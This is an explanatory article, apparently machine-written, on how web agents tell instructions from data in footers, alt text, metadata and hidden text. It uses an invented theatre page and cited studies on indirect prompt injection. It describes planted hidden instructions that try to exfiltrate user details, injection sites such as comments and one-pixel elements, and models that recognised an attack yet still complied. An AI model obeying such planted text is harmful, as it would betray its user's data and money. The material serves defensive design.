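# How AI agents should treat footers, alt text, metadata and fine print when deciding what counts as an instruction

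## What a web page contains and why an agent must sort it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a user's goal by taking actions, such as opening web pages, filling in forms and buying goods. Site owners write much of what it reads for human visitors, but a web page contains much more text than most visitors notice. Besides the article or product, a page usually has a menu, a footer with the company's address and terms, alt text (a written description of an image, for people who cannot see it), metadata such as a summary for search engines, and conditions of sale in small type. Any of these can contain a fact that the user's task depends on, or a sentence that an attacker put there for the agent to obey.

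The agent therefore has to sort what it reads into passages that may direct it, passages that only inform it and passages it can ignore. One shortcut is to sort by location, which means relying on the main text, discounting the footer and fine print, and discarding anything a visitor cannot see. How well this works depends on what each location contains and who can write there.

### How a request and a page become one sequence

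Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two theatre tickets. The agent's software keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with the speaker's role. One message holds the standing instructions of the business that runs the agent, and another holds the user's request. The model responds by calling a tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide to one such tool for its Claude models, explains that Anthropic's servers retrieve the full text at the address, extracting it first if the document is a PDF, and Claude works on the result. In a sample response from Anthropic, a single text field holds the whole of a fetched article, with its address, title and retrieval time alongside.

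The software adds the fetched text to the list as one more message, then uses a chat template to join the messages end to end. The template, a formatting rule that comes with each model, also inserts control tokens, which mark where a speaker's turn begins or ends. A tokenizer then cuts the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for people who run openly available models, explains, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". The markers are a convention and can differ even between models built from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both derive from Mistral-7B, but the first marks the start and end of a user's message, while the second labels each speaker. Each model learned its own markers in training and performs far worse with the wrong ones.

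The model thus receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the theatre's page as one sequence of tokens. It uses all of it to predict one token after another until it has produced an answer or another action. The markers show where the fetched page starts and stops, but they don't separate the parts within it. The ticket price, the footer and a stranger's review follow one another as text, unless the format preserves some of the page's structure.

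Gupta and Tembey (2026) explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that models lack a hard barrier between instructions and data because the same layers of the network process every token, whatever its source. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models judge where a text comes from more by how it sounds than by the tag around it.

Database software can enforce a hard barrier between data and commands. In SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the visitor's entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent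 protection because they only predict the next token, and that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. On this view, a better comparison is the "confused deputy", a program with privileges that an outsider manipulates into using them on the outsider's behalf. An agent that holds a user's payment card fits this description well. Training can still make a model much less likely to obey a planted command, but without the certainty that a parameterised query gives.

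### Who may command the agent

The sequence does not determine who may give instructions, so developers set rules for this. A principal is a party whose instructions the agent should follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, which develops the model; operators, the businesses that build products on it; and users. OpenAI's corresponding document, the *Model Spec* (2025), has a similar ranking but uses "developer" for what Anthropic calls an operator.

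Neither company counts a web page as a principal. Anthropic puts search results, documents and the output of tools under "conversational inputs", and wants Claude to treat any instructions in them as information. OpenAI places quoted text and tool output at the bottom of its ranking, with no authority by default. (OpenAI revised its document in August 2026; the changes that it lists in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention this rule.)

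Authority here means a passage's standing to direct the agent. It differs from evidential weight, which is how far the agent relies on the passage as information about the world or the task. A notice that a theatre shuts its doors at 7.30 has no authority over the agent, but the agent should still use the information. In Anthropic's example, a user shows Claude an email in which somebody asks for certain things to be done. Claude shouldn't simply do them, but the request is a fact about the email that can help it work out what the user needs.

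A principal can also delegate authority to a text. Delegation may be explicit, as when a user tells the agent to follow the instructions on a page, or implicit. In OpenAI's example of the implicit kind, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the README file that comes with the code. Both kinds have limits. OpenAI imagines a shop that tells its assistant to adapt its style to a customer's written preferences but ignore anything in them that would change the substance of its behaviour. The preferences include a closing phrase and a demand for whatever shipping discount the customer requests. The assistant should use the phrase and refuse free shipping. In another case, a user sends the agent to a company wiki for new security procedures, but an attacker has added a step that switches off two-factor authentication. The agent should stop and ask, even though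 the user told it to follow the page.

Shopping doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. OpenAI holds that a random web page "should not be trusted at all", but an agent can't buy a ticket without following the site's steps for choosing a seat, confirming it and paying. A user who asks an agent to buy from a particular site must therefore be delegating some authority to that site, but it is hard to say how much. A mistake costs money, and OpenAI lists ticket purchases among the side effects that an agent should keep under control.

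Indirect prompt injection is text that someone places in content a model reads, such as a web page, to redirect the model from its user's task. In direct injection, the user supplies the hostile text. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration of the indirect form in 2023. It defines the attack as one in which instructions in outside content influence the agent although their source has no legitimate authority to direct it.

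An injection can be present without the attack succeeding. Gupta and Tembey count a success only when the model's response materially carries out the planted instructions, so quoting them or warning the user about them does not count. A model can also recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It covered 634 turns in which the model had encountered an injection and a probe of its internal state had detected it. In 47.0% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but then acted without defending against it.

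### Boilerplate, low-salience, hidden and machine-only text

People who talk about "the stuff nobody reads" on a web page tend to run together four properties.

Boilerplate is text that a site repeats across its pages. A navigation menu is boilerplate, and it is also prominent and useful. Boilerplate can take up much of a page. In an informal test described in *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, rhyannonjoy had Claude fetch a short page and describe what arrived. Claude estimated that navigation made up roughly the first 60–65% of the characters. This estimate covers a single page, so it serves only as an illustration.

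Low-salience text is in plain view, but readers seldom notice it. A footnote that appears on one page only is low-salience without being boilerplate.

Hidden text is in the body of the page, where a browser would normally display it, but styling keeps it out of sight. The simplest example is white text on a white background.

Machine-only text never appears in the browser window, however the page is styled. Examples include HTML comments, which are notes that programmers leave in the page's source code, and HTTP headers, which are short labelled lines that the server sends before the page.

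Software detects hidden text and machine-only text in different ways. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems and checked which ones a human visitor could see. They could classify headers, comments and metadata as invisible immediately. For text in the body of a page, they had to load the page in a browser, wait for it to finish rendering, and check the size, colour and position of the element containing the text.

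A passage can have more than one of these properties. A notice of fees in the footer of every page, for instance, is both boilerplate and low-salience. None of the four properties shows who wrote a passage or whether it is true. For example, web authors hide screen-reader text from sight so that assistive software can read it aloud to blind visitors, and they may do so with the same styling an attacker would use.

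### The theatre-booking page

An invented example shows how these distinctions apply. A user tells an agent to buy two tickets for Saturday evening, side by side, and to spend no more than £85. The theatre's booking page offers suitable seats at £40 each. It also contains six passages that a hurried visitor would miss.

| Passage | Where it sits | Properties | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking fee | Footer of every page on the site | Boilerplate, low-salience | A fee of £3 applies to each ticket |
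| Seat confirmation | Beside the seat map, for screen readers | Hidden | Select a seat, then press Confirm; the theatre does not hold the seat until then |
| Wheelchair places | Footnote to the seating plan | Low-salience | Customers must book wheelchair places by telephone |
| Request about summaries | HTTP header | Machine-only | The theatre asks AI systems not to summarise the page |
| Diversion of details | White text on white, below the reviews | Hidden | An unknown author wants AI assistants to send the user's details to an outside address |
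| Group bookings | Small print above the payment button | Low-salience | Parties of ten or more must book through the box office |

The booking fee brings the price to £86, a pound over the limit. An agent that never read the footer would believe the purchase was within budget, at least until the checkout showed a total. The sentence about confirming a seat is also useful. A sighted visitor sees the chosen seat change colour, but an agent that works from text may have no other sign that the seat is still open to other buyers.

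The footnote on wheelchair places does not affect the request as the user phrased it, but it would change the whole task if one of the two people used a wheelchair. The group rule is genuine but does not apply to a party of two. An agent that followed every rule it found would go to the box office unnecessarily.

The header is a site directive, a site owner's request to automated visitors about access or use. Khodayari and colleagues found real examples of such headers, with 6,535 instructions in a field named X-AI and another 1,022 in one named X-LLM. Of all the instructions they collected, 99% are cruder than the theatre's polite request because they are written to override the model's task outright. They also count notices that restrict copying or reuse as injections, so the distinction between a site directive and an attack depends partly on how the terms are defined. The header hardly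 matters for the ticket purchase, but it would if the user also asked what the play was about.

The white text below the reviews is hidden and addresses AI systems. That combination is a suspicion signal, a feature that makes a passage more likely to be an attack. Neither feature alone would show that the text is an attack, since the seat instructions are hidden too and plenty of text addressed to AI systems is harmless. In a 2026 sweep of the public web, Google found some site owners advising AI systems on what context to add to a summary, others trying to turn the systems away, and a few trying to steal data. Attempts at theft seem to be rare. Among 15,387 confirmed instructions, Khodayari and colleagues found 13 attempts to obtain system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to the model) or other secrets. The theatre page includes such an attempt because obeying it would harm the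 user more than any other mistake the page could lead an agent to make.

The six are hard to sort by their wording. All but the fee statement tell somebody to do or not do something, and the one the agent most needs to act on, about pressing Confirm, is phrased as a command, just like the hostile one.

### The order of work

To prepare an agent for this page, a builder first chooses a representation, the form in which the page reaches the model. An agent that works from screenshots won't see the hostile line or the header, but it will also miss the seat instructions. The builder then labels regions, so that a footer is marked as a footer and concealed text as concealed. Labels are of little use unless the builder also learns what honest text and what attacks usually appear in each region. The builder can only then set a rule for how much authority and evidential weight each passage gets.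 Software around the model has to enforce that rule, for instance by refusing to send the user's details to an address that the purchase does not require, because the model may recognise an attack and still go along with it. Finally, the builder tests the agent on harmless pages as well as hostile ones, because an agent that ignored all six passages would resist the attack but still overspend.

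## Choosing the form in which the agent reads the page

An agent's software can give the model a web page as plain text, Markdown, HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. The choice determines which of the theatre's six passages the model receives. It also determines whether the model can tell that a sentence came from a footer, or that a visitor could not have seen it.

### Five forms of the same page

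Software makes plain text by stripping the tags from a page's HTML and keeping the words between them. Markdown also keeps the words, and adds light punctuation to mark headings, lists, links and tables. HTML is the page's source code, with its tags, comments and attributes (settings written inside a tag, such as an image's alt text). The browser builds the accessibility tree for screen readers and similar software, giving each element a role, such as "button", and a name. A screenshot shows the part of the page currently in the window.

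*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts web agents by the form in which they mainly read the page. The computer-use agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work from screenshots. Browser Use, an open-source framework, parses HTML, and the WebSurfer agent in Microsoft's AutoGen reads the accessibility tree. An agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll before it can use a button lower down the page, and if it finds the button early, it may never see the footer.

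The table below gives the usual outcome for each form. CSS is the web's styling language, which controls colour, size and visibility.

| Form | Footer | Alt text | Comments | Metadata | HTTP headers | CSS-hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Yes | No | No | Title at most | No | Yes, with no sign that it was hidden |
| Markdown | Yes, unless the tool removes boilerplate | Usually | No | With some tools | No | Usually, with no sign that it was hidden |
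| HTML | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, sometimes with the styling that hides it |
| Accessibility tree | Yes | Yes | No | Title at most | No | Some of it |
| Screenshot | After scrolling | No | No | No | No | No |

HTTP headers are sent separately from the page, so even the full HTML doesn't include them. The model sees the theatre's request about summaries only if the software passes on the server's raw response.

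The accessibility tree omits only some hidden text. The browser leaves out any passage that the page's code marks as not to be displayed, but white text on a white background stays in, because the tree does not record colour. The theatre's hostile line would appear there as an ordinary sentence, next to the seat instructions that the tree is meant to carry. HTML includes the styling when it is written inside the tag, but many sites keep it in a separate stylesheet. The model then sees only a class name (a label such as "x7") and cannot tell that it turns the text white.

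HTML is also long. In *Dripper*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured 14,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found that 29.3% exceeded 32,000 tokens and 21.0% exceeded 128,000. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) describes a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two short entries in the accessibility tree.

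The quality of the accessibility tree depends on how carefully the site's developers labelled the page's elements. Vardanyan found well-known form builders with unlabelled buttons, and pages that put a field's help text at the end of the document, unconnected to the field. Screenshots avoid that problem, but models often miss small targets in them. Calendars with cells 24 pixels wide caused repeated failures, and a theatre's seat map would probably be as hard. Vardanyan's agent combines the tree with occasional screenshots. It completed about 85% of the 53 challenges in a benchmark called WebGames, compared with 95.7% for people.

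On phones, screenshots seem to add less. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 300 trials across 25 Android apps with two OpenAI models that are now old. The models did only marginally better when given a screenshot in addition to the phone's text description of the screen. That description includes hidden and off-screen elements, so an agent that skips screenshots to cut costs or protect privacy still reads text its user can't see.

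### The same form from different tools

Two tools can extract different text from the same page. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three popular extractors over the same Common Crawl pages and passed the results through the same quality filter. Of the pages that passed the filter with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one. They were assembling training data for language models, so this figure doesn't measure what an agent would miss on a single page.

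Their comparison of how extractors handle tables is more relevant to agents. jusText generally deletes tables, Resiliparse sometimes merges columns, and Trafilatura writes tables in Markdown but can lose the cell contents. On a theatre page that lists prices by row, an agent could end up with no prices, prices attached to the wrong seats, or an empty grid. A builder therefore needs to know which extractor produced the agent's text and with what settings, not just whether it is plain text or Markdown.

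### How software removes boilerplate

Many extractors also try to delete everything except the main content. They were built for search engines and text collections, where menus and footers are noise. *Boilerplate Detection using Shallow Text Features* (Kohlschütter, Fankhauser and Nejdl, 2010) describes an early and influential method, available as software called Boilerpipe.

It first splits the page into blocks, starting a new block at every HTML tag except a link. It then measures each block in two ways:

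- Link density = words inside links ÷ all words in the block.
- Text density = words on full lines ÷ number of full lines, after wrapping the text at 80 characters. The last line doesn't count unless it is the only one.

Menus have a high link density. Ordinary prose has a text density of about ten or more, while labels and buttons fall well below that. A classifier uses link density and either text density or a simple word count to mark each block as content or boilerplate. The software then joins the content blocks and discards the rest.

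Some extractors also look at tag and class names, and drop anything a developer has called "nav" or "footer". Others compare pages from the same site and drop text that recurs. Vogels, Ganea and Eickhoff (2018) point out in *Web2Text* that this comparison works poorly on a site with only one page. An agent that has opened only one page of a large site has much the same problem.

The foot of the theatre's page shows how the word-count version of Boilerpipe works. Suppose it contains three blocks.

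| Block | Words | Linked words | Link density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, What's on, Your visit, Contact us | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
| A fee of £3 applies to each ticket. See our terms of sale. | 13 | 3 | 0.23 |
| Copyright 2026 The Theatre Company. All rights reserved. | 8 | 0 | 0.00 |

The classifier labels the row of links boilerplate because its link density is above one third. The fee notice passes that test, with a link density of 0.23. But more than 56% of the words in the preceding block are links, so the classifier applies a stricter rule to the notice: a block of 40 words or fewer is boilerplate if the block after it has 17 words or fewer. The notice has 13 words and the copyright line after it has 8, so the classifier labels the notice boilerplate too.

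The word-count classifier deletes the notice because of the neighbouring blocks, not its wording, which in practice means because it is in a footer. It would have kept the same sentence directly after an unlinked paragraph about the seats. The simplest rule that Kohlschütter and colleagues tested, which rejects blocks with a text density below 10.5, would have kept the notice, because it fits on one line and so has a density of 13.

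The same rules keep any block of more than 40 words if no more than a third of those words are link text. A long hidden paragraph without links will therefore survive wherever an attacker puts it on the page. Boilerpipe doesn't check whether text is visible, because that would require rendering the page, which Kohlschütter and colleagues avoided because it takes too much computation. On the theatre's page, it could remove the text that mentions the fee while keeping the text that attempts the theft.

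Kohlschütter and colleagues designed their classifier to delete such notices. They treat a copyright or disclaimer notice at the end of a page as boilerplate even if it is a complete sentence. They trained the classifier on 621 news articles, in which boilerplate made up 79% of the blocks and 35% of the words. Treating these notices as boilerplate is sensible for a reader who wants the article, but a customer has more use for the disclaimer.

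### From word counts to language models

Researchers usually grade extractors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the kept text that belongs to the main content) and recall (the share of the main content that the tool kept). A perfect score is 1. On the news articles, keeping everything gave an average F1 of 0.68, and the word-count classifier raised it to 0.91. On CleanEval, a more varied collection of pages, keeping everything already scored 0.89 and the best method scored 0.91. The benefit of removing text outside the main content depends heavily on the kind of page.

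Readability, the tool behind the reader view in Mozilla's Firefox browser, also scores parts of a page by text density. Later systems learned from many more clues. Web2Text measures 128 features of each block, including its position in the source code and whether the text around it contains an email address. One neural network estimates the probability that a block is content, and another estimates the probability of each pair of labels for neighbouring blocks. The system chooses the labels that maximise

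∏ p(label of block i) × [∏ p(labels of blocks i and i+1)]^0.1

The small exponent gives the neighbours little influence, and Vogels and colleagues found that including them helped only marginally. Web2Text reached an F1 of 0.86 on CleanEval, against 0.81 for Boilerpipe's default setting. It also removes images and the page's head section before it labels anything, so alt text and metadata are always lost.

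Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2020), in *Boilerplate Removal using a Neural Sequence Labeling Model*, replaced the hand-made features with BoilerNet, a network that takes only the HTML tags and words as input. On pages collected from Google searches, it scored 0.78, against 0.68 for Web2Text and 0.39 for Boilerpipe. Leonhardt and colleagues say that older methods struggle with boilerplate in well-formed sentences, such as copyright statements, and that BoilerNet identifies it more accurately. This helps a shopping agent skip irrelevant text, but it may also remove a notice of fees, which is also a well-formed sentence at the bottom of a page.

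Current extractors use language models. Dripper, also known as MinerU-HTML, divides the page into blocks and has a small model label each one "main" or "other". Because the model only labels text, it cannot add text that wasn't on the page. To save tokens, the software first deletes scripts, styles, headers and sidebars, along with every attribute except class names and identifiers, which cuts the average page from 44,590 tokens to 6,960. The final output comes from a second copy of the page that has been through the same cleaning, so it lacks any warning that was in a sidebar and any inline styling that showed a passage was invisible.

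Liu, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark of 7,809 pages, on which Dripper scored 0.878. Trafilatura, probably the most common rule-based tool, scored 0.640, and GPT-5, a far larger model, scored 0.902. *AICC* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Dripper scored 0.818 overall on the same benchmark and 0.769 on pages with tables.

Other extractors are specialised. *PACE* (2026) trains a separate extractor for each publisher, which suits a company that reads the same few sites every day better than an agent that might be sent to any site. *news-crawler-LM* (2026) trains a small model on the output of rule-based extractors so that it can handle unfamiliar publishers. A model trained this way presumably also learns to keep and discard the same kinds of text as the rules do.

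*WCXB* (Foley, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison for an agent builder because it reports scores by type of page. It compares 13 extractors on 1,497 pages, and the figures below come from those pages. Foley also wrote the leading tool, rs-trafilatura, and tuned it on the same pages. It still led when Foley ran seven of the tools on 511 held-out pages, scoring 0.903 against 0.841 for Trafilatura.

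| Page type | rs-trafilatura | MinerU-HTML | Trafilatura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.924 |
| Documentation | 0.931 | 0.838 | 0.888 |
| Service | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.751 |
| Forum | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.575 |
| Collection of products | 0.713 | 0.506 | 0.518 |
| Listing | 0.704 | 0.710 | 0.550 |
| Single product | 0.670 | 0.619 | 0.562 |

Extractors work well on articles but badly on product pages, which is a problem for agents that buy things. Foley traces the failures to how sites are built. Many shops store product details in JSON-LD, a block of structured data meant for search engines, and an extractor that reads only the visible part of the page misses it. On forums, some tools treat anything with "comment" in its class name as clutter and delete the discussion.

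Foley also checked whether each tool kept the phrases that a correct extraction must contain and left out those that it must not. Trafilatura kept 69.5% of the required phrases and let in 6.6% of the unwanted ones. Resiliparse kept 74.5% but let in 22.8%. Goose3, the strictest tool, let in only 2.4% but lost half of the required phrases. Builders therefore have to choose between a cleaner page and a fuller one, and an agent that spends money probably needs the fuller one.

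An extractor with a perfect score could still be unsafe for shopping. Foley counts footers and cookie banners as boilerplate, so a tool that kept the theatre's booking fee would normally score lower.

### Deleting what a site repeats

Removing boilerplate from a page can also remove useful text. One system that removes it is EZCollegeApp, described in *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026). EZCollegeApp collects pages from colleges' admissions sites, indexes the text, and suggests answers beside the fields of an application form. To keep menus and banners from crowding out relevant passages when it searches the index, it skips elements with names such as "nav", "footer" and "cookie-banner", drops or downgrades regions with little text or many links, and removes blocks that appear word for word on more than half of a college's pages.

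The crawler typically reads up to 50 pages per college, so after a full crawl the rule as described deletes any block that appears on 26 or more of them. If a college puts its application deadline in a banner on every admissions page, the rule would delete every copy, and the deadline would survive only if some page also stated it in other words. A notice that the college no longer accepts test scores, or an address for applicants who need disability support, could be lost in the same way. Colleges repeat notices like these because they concern every applicant. Repetition may mean that text is unimportant, as with a menu, or that the site's owner wants everyone to see it.

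Liu, You and colleagues note that errors can lead to missed deadlines and rejected applications. In their tests, the system answered 80–85% of form questions, and 92% of its citations were relevant. Neither figure measures whether a notice is missing from the index, since a citation can be relevant even when a more important passage is absent. But the system saves each page as HTML and as a PDF, so a person could still find the notice there.

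Keeping one copy of the repeated text per site would solve most of the problem, because the repeats would no longer crowd the index. The copy would take up a few hundred words.

The rule is an unreliable defence against planted text because it would delete an instruction that a site's owner had put on every page but keep one that a stranger had left in a single comment.

### What each form does to planted instructions

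After surveying the web, Khodayari and colleagues tested how the form of a page affects whether models follow instructions planted in it. They drew 100 distinct instructions at random, each with a real page that contained it, and had 13 models summarise every page in four forms. These were plain text with the tags stripped out, HTML, the raw response (which adds the HTTP headers), and a snapshot of the rendered page made with the browser-automation tool Playwright. The snapshot preserves some information about what is visible and what a user can operate. The researchers inspected each of the 5,200 runs to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

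The last column below excludes the failed runs, on the assumption that a model that failed did not also obey.

| Form | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer | Followed, as a share of usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to information lost in conversion. Many of the instructions were in hidden parts of the page. HTML shows when a sentence is inside a comment or an element styled to be invisible, so a model can treat it as suspect. Conversion to plain text removes this markup, and the sentence then looks like any other.

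HTML and raw responses failed so often mainly because the pages were too long for some of the models. The low rates at which models followed the instruction in these formats therefore partly reflect failures, and Khodayari and colleagues warn against reading them as resistance. With the failures excluded, models still followed the instruction only about a third as often with HTML as with plain text. But small models failed most often on long pages and also followed the instruction most often overall, so the usable HTML answers come disproportionately from models that were less likely to follow it anyway. The snapshot gives cleaner evidence because it rarely failed, and models still followed the instruction less than a third as often as with plain text.

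Part of the result may have another explanation. Stripping the tags also removes headers and comments, so some of the plain-text runs probably contained no planted instruction. If so, the rate among runs that did contain one must be higher than 3.9%. The snapshot may also have left out text that the browser never displayed, in which case some of its advantage would come from removing that text rather than from visible cues. Separating the two effects would require a version of the experiment in which the model always receives the same instruction, with and without a sign that it was hidden.

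The effect also depends on the model. Small open models followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, while the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. The experiment only tested summarising. An agent with tools has other standing instructions and more ways to do harm, so the ranking of the forms is a better guide than the percentages. The experiment did not include Markdown, which many agents read. Markdown can't record colour or size, so on this point it probably behaves more like plain text than HTML.

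*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) reports a one-person test of which hidden instructions survive text extraction. In September 2026, Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, placed in an HTML comment, a block the browser does not display, white text on white, the alt text of an image, an element one pixel in size, and a visible note. Text extraction removed the comment and the alt text. The other four instructions reached the model as ordinary page text because the extractor kept all the text between the tags and ignored the styling.

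One of the instructions asked the assistant to say that the £52 subscription was free. Saxton asked a home-built system of agents about the bins in three ways, and each time it gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and acted on none of them. Flattening had removed the evidence that the instructions were hidden, but their wording was enough to identify them. They were blatant (another asked for configuration files by email), so the test is weak evidence of how the system would treat a planted sentence that sounds like part of the page.

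### What removal gains and what it destroys

An instruction removed before it reaches the model cannot redirect it. A shopping agent loses very little by dropping comments, since customers are not supposed to depend on them. It loses more by dropping alt text. Doing so stopped an attack in Saxton's test, but on another page the alt text may be the only written version of a price list that the owner uploaded as a picture.

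Main-content extraction is a worse way to remove text. It removes footers and fine print, where the theatre states its fee, but keeps a paragraph of white text below the reviews if the paragraph is long enough. It also strips the styling from what it keeps, so neither the model nor a later check can tell that a visitor would never have seen the white text.

A builder can give the model a short form of the page, such as Markdown or the accessibility tree, and keep the full HTML and the rendered page for the software to check. For the theatre, the short form should include one copy of the footer and the small print above the payment button. The software should look for hidden text before it converts the page to the short form, while it can still detect that the line below the reviews is white text on a white background.

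## Telling regions apart by markup and visibility

Before software simplifies a page for the model, it can gather two kinds of evidence about each passage. The first is the site's markup, which may label the passage as a footer, small print or an image description, and so records what the author says it is for. The second comes from the browser, which can measure the passage's size, colour and position after laying out the page and check whether anything covers it. These measurements indicate whether a visitor could have read the passage.

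### What the markup promises

HTML has elements for the main regions of a page. Screen readers present these regions as landmarks that blind visitors can jump to directly. Each landmark has a role from ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for describing pages to assistive software. A page author can use the element that carries the role or write the role on any other element.

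| Element | Landmark role | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| main | main | The content that the page exists to present |
| nav | navigation | A menu or other group of links |
| aside | complementary | Material that supports the main content but could stand apart from it |
| footer | contentinfo | Information about the page, such as its publisher and copyright |

The HTML definitions of aside and footer are broader than the names suggest. WHATWG's *Sections*, a chapter of the HTML standard, allows an aside to hold background material, a pull quote or advertising. A footer belongs to the nearest section around it, so a page of blog posts can have a footer under each post as well as one for the whole site. According to MDN, a reference site for web developers, a footer inside an article, aside, main, nav or section element does not become a contentinfo landmark. An agent that treated every footer element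 as site-wide boilerplate would wrongly discard the date in a post's footer.

A footer doesn't have to come last. One of WHATWG's examples has the same footer at the top and bottom of the page. Footers can also contain long licence agreements, and some sites have "fat footers" with pictures, articles and special offers. WHATWG says that elements like the footer mainly help authors keep their markup tidy and "are not intended to impose specific structures on authors". An agent therefore can't tell much from the label about whether the contents matter to a buyer.

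The small element marks side comments. W3C's *The small element* lists disclaimers, caveats, legal restrictions and copyright notices as typical contents, and specifies that the element does not lower the importance of emphasised words. The theatre could put its rule for parties of ten or more in a small element and mark the word "must" as important without contradicting itself. An agent that discounted the rule because of the element would be giving the markup a meaning that W3C did not.

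An author who considers an image purely decorative leaves its alt attribute empty, and screen readers then skip the image. According to HTML5 Accessibility, a site that tests browser support for these features, this is the only way to mark a decorative image that conforms to the HTML standard. In a WHATWG example, a photograph of the music-hall singer Marie Lloyd has an empty alt beside a paragraph that names her. If the attribute is missing, the author hasn't indicated whether the image is decorative or contains information, such as a price list.

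### How an unseen attribute becomes text

Besides its role and name, an element in the accessibility tree can have a description, which explains more. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026) sets out how a browser works out the name and the description. For the name, the browser goes through the possible sources in a fixed order and normally stops at the first that yields text. In outline:

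1. If the element is hidden, it gets no name, unless another element's label refers to it.
2. If it has an aria-labelledby attribute, the browser joins together the text of the elements that the attribute points to.
3. If it has an aria-label attribute, the browser uses the text in that attribute.
4. If HTML provides a label of its own, such as an image's alt text, the browser uses that.
5. For buttons, links and some other roles, the browser collects the text inside the element.
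6. If nothing else has worked, the browser uses the tooltip.

The description comes from a separate list that starts with aria-describedby, an attribute that points to explanatory text elsewhere on the page.

Sighted visitors never see an aria-label, and they see alt text only when an image fails to load. Both appear in the accessibility tree as plain strings, without the name of the attribute they came from. An accessible name can also include words that aren't in the HTML because the site's stylesheet adds them before or after an element.

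The form field that Vardanyan uses as an example of long HTML also shows how this works. On screen, the heading "Total Weight (kg)" has an asterisk after it. The asterisk has the aria-label "Required question", and the text box's aria-labelledby attribute points to the heading. The browser takes the heading's text, replaces the asterisk with its label, and names the box "Total Weight (kg) Required question". It also follows the box's aria-describedby attribute to a warning and adds the description "This is a required question".

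The field also contains the prompt "Your answer", but the developer gave it the attribute aria-hidden, which removes an element and everything inside it from the tree. The agent therefore reads a phrase that isn't on the screen and misses one that the developer wrote for the screen. Neither matters here, but a shop could put the same attribute on a notice of fees. Sighted customers would still see the notice, but blind customers and any agent that reads the tree would miss it.

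Because of the order of the steps, the tree can differ from what the screen shows. Since aria-label comes before the text inside the element, a button that displays "Add insurance for £5" can have the name "Confirm". An agent that works from the tree would press it and buy the insurance. Most such mismatches are probably careless mistakes. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), a yearly survey based on a crawl of some 17 million sites, warns that they confuse people who control a page by voice. Software can find them by comparing each button's name with the text it displays.

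The first step is also weaker than it looks, because W3C defines "hidden" narrowly. The definition covers text that the page's code removes from display, text that the code makes invisible while keeping its space, and anything marked aria-hidden. Fully transparent text, text positioned off the screen and text behind another object stay in the accessibility tree. An author can also restore undisplayed text by referring to it with aria-labelledby or aria-describedby, and the browser must then include everything inside the element. This lets developers supply help for a form field without cluttering the form, but an agent that reads the tree may therefore receive a sentence even when it has been hidden in the strictest way.

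### Why honest pages hide text

Many pages begin with a skip link, a hidden link usually worded "Skip to main content" that appears when someone reaches it with the keyboard and lets them jump past the menu. HTTP Archive found skip links on about 24% of pages. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation that checks a million popular home pages each year, found them on 13.7%. A detector that treated hidden commands near the top of a page as attacks would raise a false alarm on all of these pages.

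Labels on icon buttons are even more common. For a search button that shows only a magnifying glass, the developer writes "Search" in an aria-label for anyone who can't see the icon. About 70% of desktop pages in HTTP Archive's survey use aria-label somewhere, and more than a quarter of buttons take their name from it. Another 9% of desktop buttons have no name, so an agent that reads the accessibility tree has to guess what they do.

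Form help often comes through aria-describedby, which appears on 17% of pages. The description for a membership number field might say how many digits to enter, while a sighted visitor might see that advice only after making a mistake.

Collapsed panels hide text from all visitors until someone opens them. The attribute that records whether a panel is open appears on 40% of desktop pages. A theatre might keep its refund terms in such a panel, under a question about cancelled performances. An agent that reads the HTML normally gets those terms immediately, while one that reads the accessibility tree may have to open the panel first.

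The theatre's seat instructions are screen-reader text. Developers usually hide such text with a ready-made style class such as "sr-only" or "visually-hidden". According to HTTP Archive, these classes typically move the text off the screen, clip it or shrink its box to nothing, while keeping it in the accessibility tree. A blind customer hears it as ordinary content, in the same voice as the rest of the page. An agent that discarded all invisible text would miss the seat instructions.

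### Testing whether a visitor could see a passage

The table lists the tests that Khodayari and colleagues used to decide which planted instructions a person could have seen. Most of these tests would also flag legitimate text.

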